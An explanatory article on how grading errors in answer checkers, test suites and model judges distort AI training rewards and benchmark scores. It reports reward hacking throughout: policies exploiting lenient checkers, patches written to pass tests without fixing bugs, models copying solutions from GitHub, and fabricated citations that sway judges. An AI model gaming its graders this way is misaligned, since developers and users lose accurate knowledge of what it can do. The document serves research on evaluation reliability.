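# Model judges and exact checks: how grading error affects AI training and reported capability

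## Exact checks and model judges as sources of a score

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers, code, essays and proofs. To improve a model or compare it with another, developers need to score what it writes, and they have two main sources for the score. An *exact check* is a fixed program or rule, such as the rules of a board game, an answer key, a suite of tests for code, or a proof checker that confirms each step of a formal proof. It applies its rule exactly, but the rule may differ from what its author wanted. A *model judge* is a language model that reads and grades another model's output.

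During training, the score serves as the *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. To measure what the model can do after training, developers run it on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, and publish the share of outputs that the check or judge accepted. A grading error in the reward alters the model, whereas an error in a published measurement misleads readers but leaves the model unchanged.

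### How a score trains a model

The usual way to train on a score is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes several outputs for each prompt, and a check or a judge scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats with the updated model, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. An output's quality affects training only through its score, so the policy gets better at whatever earns a high score.

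The reward for training chatbots traditionally came from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced that network with a program on tasks where a program could check the response, and named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). On grade-school maths problems, the program extracted the final number from each response and compared it with the answer key. On prompts with a formal constraint, a small function tested whether the response met it. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on a harder maths benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5%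 on GSM8K, probably because it had little room to improve.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other tasks that allow exact checks: code that a developer can run against tests, formal proofs, factual questions with a database entry behind them, and games with a winner. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a program gives the same score every time, instantly and at almost no cost, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can find.

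The *Guide* goes further and counts "absence of reward model error" as the main advantage of RLVR, except that a policy may find incorrect outputs that pass the check. It leaves out the opposite error, in which the check rejects a correct answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a checker that compares strings of characters can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". "Verifiable" therefore describes the task more than any particular checker.

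### Why developers turned to model judges

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Human graders have long been the standard for such work, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Researchers therefore built automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation, which score an output against reference texts. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), these metrics are cheap and repeatable, but they require a target that someone can write down in advance, and they do badly on open-ended text.

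*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made model judges respectable. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had noticed that people strongly preferred chat-tuned models to the raw models, while standard multiple-choice benchmarks barely distinguished the two. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on topics from writing to maths, and set up Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and voted for the better response. They then tested whether GPT-4, at that time the strongest model available, would prefer the same responses as people. It agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

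That result is about preference, and a judge that shares people's taste in chat responses can still accept a wrong answer in algebra. Zheng and colleagues reported such cases, along with several biases towards particular kinds of response. Model judging spread anyway because the alternative for most open-ended tasks was human grading, which few could afford. Developers soon used the verdicts as rewards as well as for comparing models.

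### Forms of judging

In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees a prompt and one response and gives a grade, often from 1 to 10. This scales well because each response needs only one grading, but Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute grades may shift when the judge changes. In side-by-side comparison, the judge decides which of two responses is better, and may be allowed to call a tie. This picks up small differences that separate grades would miss. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

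A judge can also receive a *reference answer*, an answer held to be correct. It then only has to check whether a response matches the reference, rather than work out whether the response is right. In a test of ten maths questions, each graded in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also recommends a reference to guard against a preference for wordy responses, because it gives the judge something other than length to go by.

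Where no single answer is right, developers may write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, attribute the growing interest in rubrics to their use in training models on tasks that are otherwise hard to verify. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the marks into a reward by a weighted average:

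$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a medical rubric has one of each and a response misses only the important one, its reward is 1.3 divided by 2.0, or 0.65. The formula reduces to RLVR when there is a single criterion and an answer key replaces the judge. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall grade, which did better in their experiments than the fixed weights.

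The same model can be both judge and policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that replaces conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy grades outputs itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its grading together with its writing. A judge can also gather evidence beyond the text it is given. You et al. describe judges that run code, open files or search the web before they decide. Such a judge may use an exact check, which makes the distinction between exact checks and model judges slightly less clear, although a language model still gives the verdict.

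### Four combinations of source and use

Two sources and two uses make four combinations, and DeepSeek used all of them for an earlier model, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Source of the score | Used as a reward | Used as a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Answer keys for maths problems and test cases for code | AIME 2024, a maths competition with numerical answers |
| Model judge | A reward model that scores helpfulness | ArenaHard, a set of open-ended prompts with GPT-4 as the judge |

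(The reward model in the lower left cell is a language model with an extra component that returns a number in place of text, so it belongs with the judges.)

To compare the two sources in this table, the use of the score has to stay fixed. For rewards, that means training two copies of one model, one on each source, and testing both copies in the same way. For measurements, it means grading the same outputs twice, once with each source. Comparing opposite corners of the table changes both the source and the use, so either could be responsible for the difference. For example, someone might conclude that exact checks are the better source because training on them has produced strong mathematical reasoning, while judged benchmarks are open to dispute, but that compares a reward with a measurement.

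In the last stage of training, the score of DeepSeek's model rose from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME 2024 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, which uses a model judge. This difference does not prove that rewards from a judge mostly raise scores from a judge, because the stage combined exact checks with preference-based rewards and used the latter only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. DeepSeek attributed the small gain in maths to the heavy reasoning training that had come before. The reward model had also learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that another DeepSeek model ranked using a prompt in ArenaHard's format. Some of the 17-point gain on ArenaHard may reflect better responses and some may reflect a closer fit to that style of judging, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

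The problem is worse when the same model judge is used for both training and evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reward their policies and to evaluate them, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also uses one model-based verifier for training and testing. If the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, the evaluation will count the exploit as ability. Gunjal and colleagues also used a multiple-choice science benchmark with an answer key, which offers some protection. Their best method beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on the judged medical benchmark and by 7% on the science one. The difference between these gains is not an estimate of the judge's error, because the two benchmarks cover different subjects and the policies had trained on different data.

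### Counting a judge's errors

A *false positive* is a wrong or bad output that the check or judge accepts, and a *false negative* is a right or good output that it rejects. In an invented example, a judge grades 100 answers, 60 of which are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Incorrect answers | 8 (false positives) | 32 | 40 |
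| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 54 out of 60, or 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 32 out of 40, or 0.80. *Youden's J* combines them:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 = 0.90 + 0.80 - 1 = 0.70$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, which reflects that its verdicts carry no information. Its accuracy on these 100 answers would still be 60%. A negative J means that the judge accepts a larger share of incorrect answers than of correct ones.

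If acceptance earns a reward of 1 in training and rejection earns 0, J is the difference between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers. In the example, correct answers earn 0.90 on average and incorrect ones 0.20, so J is 0.70. The policy can learn only from this difference. Gupta and Joshi use J as the factor by which grading errors shrink the training signal, assuming that the errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.

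In measurement, by contrast, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can offset each other. The judge accepted 62 answers and the true number of correct answers was 60, so the published score would be off by two points even though 14 verdicts were wrong. The errors might not offset each other for a model with a different share of correct answers.

All of these figures depend on knowing which 60 answers are correct. In practice, the reference labels often come from another, stronger judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough (2026)*, a study of rubric rewards, compares the judge used in training with a stronger "golden" one and warns that agreement between them does not establish correctness. If both make the same mistakes, the table will make the judge being tested look more accurate than it is.

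### Wrong verdicts, wrong keys and wrong rules

A developer cannot tell from an error rate what to repair. Sometimes the reference answer is correct and the response matches it, but the checker or judge marks the response wrong, as can happen when one is "0.5" and the other is "1/2". A better checker or a stronger judge can fix this.

Sometimes the reference answer or the rubric is itself wrong, and even a flawless judge will then consistently reject correct responses. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of expert-level academic questions, has such errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected edition that also measures how far they bias reported accuracy. Someone has to check the answers and rubrics themselves, because a stronger judge would still grade against the same errors.

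A check can also test the wrong thing even when its answer key and verdict are both right. For example, a maths checker that looks only at the final number will accept a correct number reached by broken reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. The verdict is correct if the aim was to reward right answers, but it is a false positive if the aim was to reward sound reasoning. Changing the aim would therefore change the rates in the table above, even if every verdict stayed the same.

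### Random and systematic errors

Two judges with the same error rates can have very different effects on training. For example, one judge might accept each incorrect answer with a probability of 20%, whatever the answer looks like. Another might accept an incorrect answer only if it opens with the word "Certainly", as 8 of the 40 incorrect answers do. On average, both would produce the table above, with a J of 0.70.

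The judge that accepts at random makes *random errors*. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that is independent of the prompt and the output, given whether the output is correct. The policy cannot influence such errors, so their rate stays constant throughout training. An error that depends on the prompt or the output, such as the one triggered by "Certainly", is a *systematic error*, and its rate can change. If a policy learns to open every response with "Certainly", that judge's specificity will fall from 0.80 to zero.

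Egashira and colleagues saw a checker's error rates change during training. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where the true answer is always available, and planted faults in an otherwise correct checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. The rate of systematic false negatives can instead fall. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format, and the fault then had little effect.

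An *exploitable error* is a false positive that the policy can learn to produce. Some systematic errors don't qualify. A wrong entry in an answer key, for example, affects only one question, so no habit of writing will carry the benefit over to the next. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must produce the trigger by chance often enough for training to reinforce it. A loophole that the policy never hits by chance may have no effect, though a different policy might find it.

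The distinction between random and systematic errors still matters when a judge is used only to measure models, not to train them. Random errors affect two models with the same true accuracy equally, apart from chance, but a judge that favors answers containing "Certainly" will give a higher score to whichever model uses the word more.

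## How answer checkers and test suites go wrong

An answer checker for mathematics has to mark a free-text response as correct or incorrect. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides this work into three steps: extracting the final answer from the response, normalising it by removing differences in presentation, and comparing the result with the answer key. Any of these steps can make the checker reject a correct answer, and a careless comparison can also make it accept a wrong one.

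### From a response to a verdict

Suppose the correct answer is 1/2 and a response ends with "so the probability is 0.5." Many checkers look for the final answer inside a box, which models produce with a command in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. A checker that looks only there marks this response wrong because it has no box. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that how a checker extracts answers can by itself shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

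Even when a checker finds the answer, it may extract "0.5." with the sentence's full stop attached. Normalisation should remove the full stop, along with stray spaces, line breaks and the dollar signs around LaTeX formulas. If the full stop remains, the comparison may fail even when the answer key is 0.5.

The simplest comparison matches the answer to the key character by character, so it rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A numerical comparison converts both to decimals and accepts the answer if they are close enough. A symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal, which also works for formulas such as $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$ that have no single value. One checker that Xin tested tries all three in that order.

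"Close enough" needs a definition, and this checker's definition has a hole in it. It accepts an answer $a$ for a key $k$ if

$$\frac{|a-k|}{|k|} \le 0.0001$$

The answer 101 fails when the key is 100 because it is off by 1%, but 10,001 passes when the key is 10,000 because it is off by exactly 0.01%. Xin gave the checker 1,287 answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or higher. The average rate of 16.0% doesn't show this cutoff. Counting problems often have large whole numbers as answers, and being off by one is a typical mistake in them, so the checker can easily accept wrong answers to these problems.

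### How often checkers reject correct answers

To measure the opposite error, rejecting correct answers, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a mistake, so nobody has to judge individual cases. Four configurations of widely used checkers gave very different results.

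| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures), fractions against decimals (32%) |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes and unreadable input |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

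The last two rows show the same software library with different settings, and their results disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Papers rarely state which settings they used. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers, a problem that needs a different fix from wrong rejections.

These percentages depend heavily on the mix of rewrites. More than half of the text normaliser's cases concerned spaces and punctuation, which it handles well. Only 6% concerned fractions and decimals, and it rejected 25.4% of those. It would have lost first place in a collection with more answers like 1/2. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3% and the top two checkers swapped places.

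Real responses contain fewer traps than this. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected responses from several models to questions from four maths datasets and had GPT-4o label whether each matched its key. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. Huang and colleagues then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model. They report *recall*, which is another name for sensitivity, and *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. (The judge in the invented example above accepted 62 answers, 54 of them correct, so its precision was 0.87.)

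Precision was at least 0.99 on every dataset. Average recall was 0.86 for the checker that mostly matches text and 0.92 and 0.93 for the two that can parse LaTeX, so the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. Math-verify, one of the two that can parse LaTeX, rejected a smaller share of correct responses here than of Xin's rewrites. The correct answers they rejected included 45° where the key had π/4, and $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the key had the shorthand $C_n^4$.

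On a dataset of questions from physics, finance and other fields, the checkers' precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but their recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. Answers in this dataset have units and looser formats, and a rule that handles fractions may not match 3 hours with 180 minutes. Math-verify's recall was 0.47, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 47%.

Huang and colleagues also found that recall in mathematics fell as the models producing the answers got stronger. They attribute this to difficult questions that only strong models solve, whose answers take forms the rules don't cover. If so, a checker rejects more correct answers from the better of two models and understates the gap between them.

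### Wrong answer keys

None of these measurements can detect an error in the answer key. Huang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it agreed with the key, and Xin's rewrites carry over any error in it.

Gupta and Joshi collected estimates of how common bad references are. In one study, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong were correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors. Even HumanEval, a small and widely used set of Python exercises, has faulty reference solutions for 11% of its problems.

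An answer key with a wrong value rejects correct responses and accepts any response that gives the same wrong value. For most questions, few responses will match it. But if the key contains a common mistake, models are likely to make it too, and the checker will then reward them for it.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

Many different programs can correctly solve the same task, so developers test code by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. A program can pass these tests and still fail on other inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests to about 80 times their original number cut pass rates by as much as 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set of exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected. When researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong, so the longer suite had introduced errors of its own.

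Larger benchmarks take their tasks from real software projects. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, consists of 500 reports of bugs or missing features in open-source Python projects. For each report, a model must write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs hidden tests from the original human fix to check whether the patch solves the reported problem and whether the rest of the code still works.

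Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass these tests without solving the problem. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported success on more than 28% of the sampled tasks, and Gupta and Joshi cite that figure. Rajan has since compared each patch with the human fix by running both, and found that three of the fourteen flagged tasks accept only the correct fix. That leaves 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. A stronger model found wrong patches for 57.8%, and for 32.0% when the prompt did not include part of the human fix. The rate therefore depends on both the tests and the model attacking them, and a later model could raise it even if the tests stay the same. The sample came from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

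An attack shows that a wrong patch can pass, but not that models submit such patches when asked to fix a bug. Rajan also measured how often they do. On the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another benchmark of this type, 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from five leading models were wrong. In a public set of training examples, which its creators had kept because the patches passed, 6.9% of 873 patches that differed from the reference were wrong. In both cases, language models gave the final verdicts under strict rules for calling a patch wrong. The leaderboard figure is a lower bound, but it is far below the attack rates. It is more relevant to a published score, while the attack rate may matter more for training, because a policy rewarded for passing the tests has many chances to find the kind of wrong patch the attacker found.

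### Tests that fail correct programs

The hidden tests can also be too demanding. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one suite imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A patch that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before any test of its behaviour ran. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one human fix resolved three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the task description covered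 only the third.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate of bad tasks is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI found about 82 bad tasks out of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, and there may be more among the tasks it didn't review. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so bad tasks accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Overly strict tests and missing requirements appeared again, along with misleading descriptions. Some tests were also too weak. Engineers selected this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, whereas the review led by AI agents put it at 4.1%.

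Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks in the set and repaired or removed 480. Of these, 403 had defects of a type that makes correct solutions fail, and 56 had defects that give away part of the solution or let incomplete code pass. The remaining 21 fit neither group. The ratio of about seven to one is probably too high, because for 223 of the 403 tasks the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests, and some of those tasks may not have failed a correct patch. Without those 223 tasks, the ratio is still about three to one.

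This may be surprising, since people usually describe weak tests as the typical fault of test suites. Part of the explanation is that people notice a task that every model fails, while a task that accepts a bad patch looks like a success. The engineers also treated the two faults differently during the repair. When tests were missing, they almost always discarded the task instead of writing new tests. After the repair, Rajan sampled 100 of the remaining 642 tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the repaired benchmark, which is good evidence that it can satisfy these tests but weaker evidence that all its patches are correct.

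### Correct code that the model did not work out

A score can be misleading even when the patch and the tests are right, because the model had access to the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An overly strict test can therefore favour a model that has seen the solution over one that solves the problem without it.

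Models with internet access can look up the fix. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub, the website that hosts these projects, on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

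The same leaks exist in the tasks that developers use for training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on one reinforcement learning run, describes 305 corrections that its developers made to 114 collections of training tasks during the run. They had audited the tasks beforehand, but increasingly capable models exposed remaining flaws as they tried to maximise the reward. Some tasks included the official fix in the project's history, others returned the names of hidden tests as feedback, and one collection contained problems with no text.

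### Passing tests and passing review

A project's maintainers may reject a patch that passes good tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were deciding whether to merge them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

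The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, and METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had adopted all of these fixes years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so human review is evidently noisy too. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the models' test pass rates were still 24 percentage points higher than their corrected acceptance rates, compared with 35 points higher without the correction.

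Maintainers refused some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and those are false positives by any reasonable standard. They refused others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure, so the refusals should not be read as a false positive rate of one half. In METR's smaller, earlier *Research Update* (2025), reviewers scored agents' work on 18 tasks by hand for functionality, tests, documentation and style. The *Research Update* similarly reports that agents often wrote functionally correct code that nobody could easily use as it was.

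The models in the 2026 comparison date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The gap is evidence about what a passing test means, but it is weak evidence of how well today's models write code that maintainers like.

METR also had maintainers review patches that the tests had rejected, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that overly strict tests are widespread. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and its engineers looked for tests that would reject working code. METR's maintainers applied a standard that a third of the human fixes did not meet, so they would have rejected many working patches for reasons of style. METR's low figure is therefore not a good reason to assume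 that SWE-bench rejects few correct solutions.

### What decides the direction of the error

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a checker errs mostly by rejecting correct outputs or by accepting incorrect ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Let $C$ be the set of correct outputs and $A$ the set the checker accepts. False negatives are the outputs in $C$ but not in $A$, and false positives are those in $A$ but not in $C$.

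For an answer checker, $A$ contains the answers that its rules recognise as equal to the key. A correct answer can be written in many more ways than the rules cover, so much of $C$ may lie outside $A$. Wrong answers rarely equal the key, so very little of $A$ lies outside $C$. Huang and colleagues measured this pattern of high precision and lower recall. For a test suite, $A$ contains every program that gives the expected results on the tested inputs. These programs can do anything on other inputs, so $A$ extends beyond $C$ unless the tests are very thorough. Tests taken from a real project also reject some correct programs, because their writers wanted to confirm one particular fix, as OpenAI notes, and had no reason to allow for others.

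Adding a test can only shrink $A$, the set of accepted answers, which may remove false positives but may also create false negatives. A new rule for treating two answers as equal can only enlarge $A$, so it may remove false negatives but create false positives. For example, the numerical tolerance that correctly accepts 0.5 for 1/2 also wrongly accepts 10,001 for 10,000. Rajan found the opposite error when a language model wrote extra tests to block wrong patches. Of the tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the reference fix. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches tests that reject that solution, but the remaining tests may still reject a different correct program.

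Rules that compare answers can also accept answers they should reject. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models have to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels that the rule assigns. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Similarly, if someone misstates a theorem, a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

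## How model judges go wrong

Researchers look for a model judge's errors by experiment because, unlike an exact check, it has no rule they can read to work out what it will accept. They change one feature of the judge's input, such as the order of two responses, and keep everything else the same. If the verdicts change, that feature is influencing them.

### Order of presentation

To test whether order affects a judge's choice, researchers show it the same two responses twice, swapping their positions the second time. A judge that considered only content would pick the same response both times. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 judges with pairs from MT-Bench and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 0.5. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B,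 a small open model. A gap of 0.192 means one position wins about 69% of the time. Strong judges mostly did better than small ones, but GPT-5.4, from 2026, did worse than GPT-4o, from 2024, which had a gap of 0.045.

Repeating a question with the responses in the same order does not expose order bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would give the same answer every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most order bias of the 21 models, yet their test-retest reliability was above 0.95.

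An average near one half can also hide errors, because a judge may favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. Counting reversals, where the judge picks a different winner after the two responses swap positions, catches both biases. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that four families of open models from 2024 reversed their verdicts in 55.4% of pairs. Indecision alone cannot explain so many reversals. If a judge without order bias picks a given response with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half.

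The newest judges are much less affected by the order of the responses. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point with the position of the better response. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also reports negligible order bias, at most 0.04 in five judges mostly from 2025, but it tested them on two identical responses and allowed a tie. That test was probably too easy, because one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an order bias of 0.125 on the real pairs in MT-Bench.

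The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of judgments and stops either response from gaining by its position, but it doesn't recover the right verdict. With the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, more than half of all comparisons would become ties, including pairs where one response was clearly better.

### Length, formatting and false authority

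The effect of length is harder to isolate, since a longer response often contains more. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two responses with the verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length. Soumik instead expanded responses to about 2.8 times their length in a way that should have left the verdict a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of only 0.0025 in Norman and colleagues' study, so a correlation near zero does not rule out a large effect.

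Penalising length across the board would be a poor fix. When the shorter response was a truncated version of the longer one, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models rank one another's answers to clinicians' questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight. Longer answers presumably deserve some of that advantage, because they may be more complete.

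Formatting affected the same five judges more than length did. Soumik showed them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. Their preference for markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

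Style has little effect on GPT-6 Astra's verdicts when one answer contains a mistake. In a test by Li and colleagues using pairs in which one answer has a subtle error, GPT-6 chose the correct answer 91.8% of the time when both had the same style, and 90.1% when the wrong one was more elaborate. The accuracy of JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning, fell from 85.4% to 76.6%. These results are compatible with a strong preference for markdown in other tests, because formatting is more likely to decide the verdict when the content is identical.

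Invented citations can mislead a model judge more than a confident tone does. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added fabricated studies and institutions to wrong answers and left the correct answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, about the same as guessing. When the wrong answers instead sounded confident and the correct ones hesitant, Opus 4.6 was right 99.0% of the time. Both sets of questions came from the same benchmark, so a lack of knowledge probably explains little of the difference.

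Yin and colleagues then tried two remedies that only change the prompt. Warning Opus 4.6 about false authority before it read the answers raised its score from 78.8% to 90.6%. Asking it instead to review its first verdict for bias and decide again raised the score only to 84.4%. During the review, the judge often identified a citation as fake but still kept its verdict because the answer was relevant to the question. Across seven kinds of bias and three judges, the review helped in 20 of 21 cases, by up to 15 points. These gains depended partly on naming the bias. For long answers, a review prompt that named the bias raised Opus 4.6 from 94.0% to 98.6%, whereas a general question about bias raised it to 94.8%.

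Soumik gave judges a rubric, asked them to reason step by step and showed them each pair of responses in both orders. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not rise significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. A prompt that helps one judge may therefore do little for another. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether responses follow several instructions at once, found that verdicts often changed more with the wording of the judge's prompt than with the form of the response.

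### Leniency and harshness

A lenient judge accepts too many bad outputs, and its overall accuracy may not show it. Researchers can test for this by measuring sensitivity (the share of good outputs accepted) and specificity (the share of bad outputs rejected) separately, on outputs known to be good or bad. Li and colleagues did this with 3,000 short answers, half of them containing invented facts, and gave the judge the evidence needed to check them. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 97.1% of the correct answers but rejected only 79.6% of the invented ones, which gives a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.77.

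Most of this apparent leniency may come from bad labels. A person who did not know the labels or the verdicts re-examined the disputed cases in a subset of 240 answers. GPT-6 had made 32 errors by the original labels and 4 by the corrected ones.

Other judges are too harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human raters on seven sets of texts graded on ordered levels. On six of the sets, JEV and three inexpensive language models all gave lower grades on average than people did. For essays by language learners, 36.3% of the human grades were level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of any of these judges' grades. The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. Showing the judge some graded examples might help, but the paper did not test this.

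A judge that passes every response can still have a high rate of agreement. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a judge that had to decide whether 105 responses from frontier models described their own work faithfully. It called all of them faithful, which matched the researchers' judgment on 102 but missed all three inaccurate ones, so its J is 0. Three inaccurate responses are too few to estimate specificity reliably, but the 97% agreement is no evidence that this judge can catch an inaccuracy.

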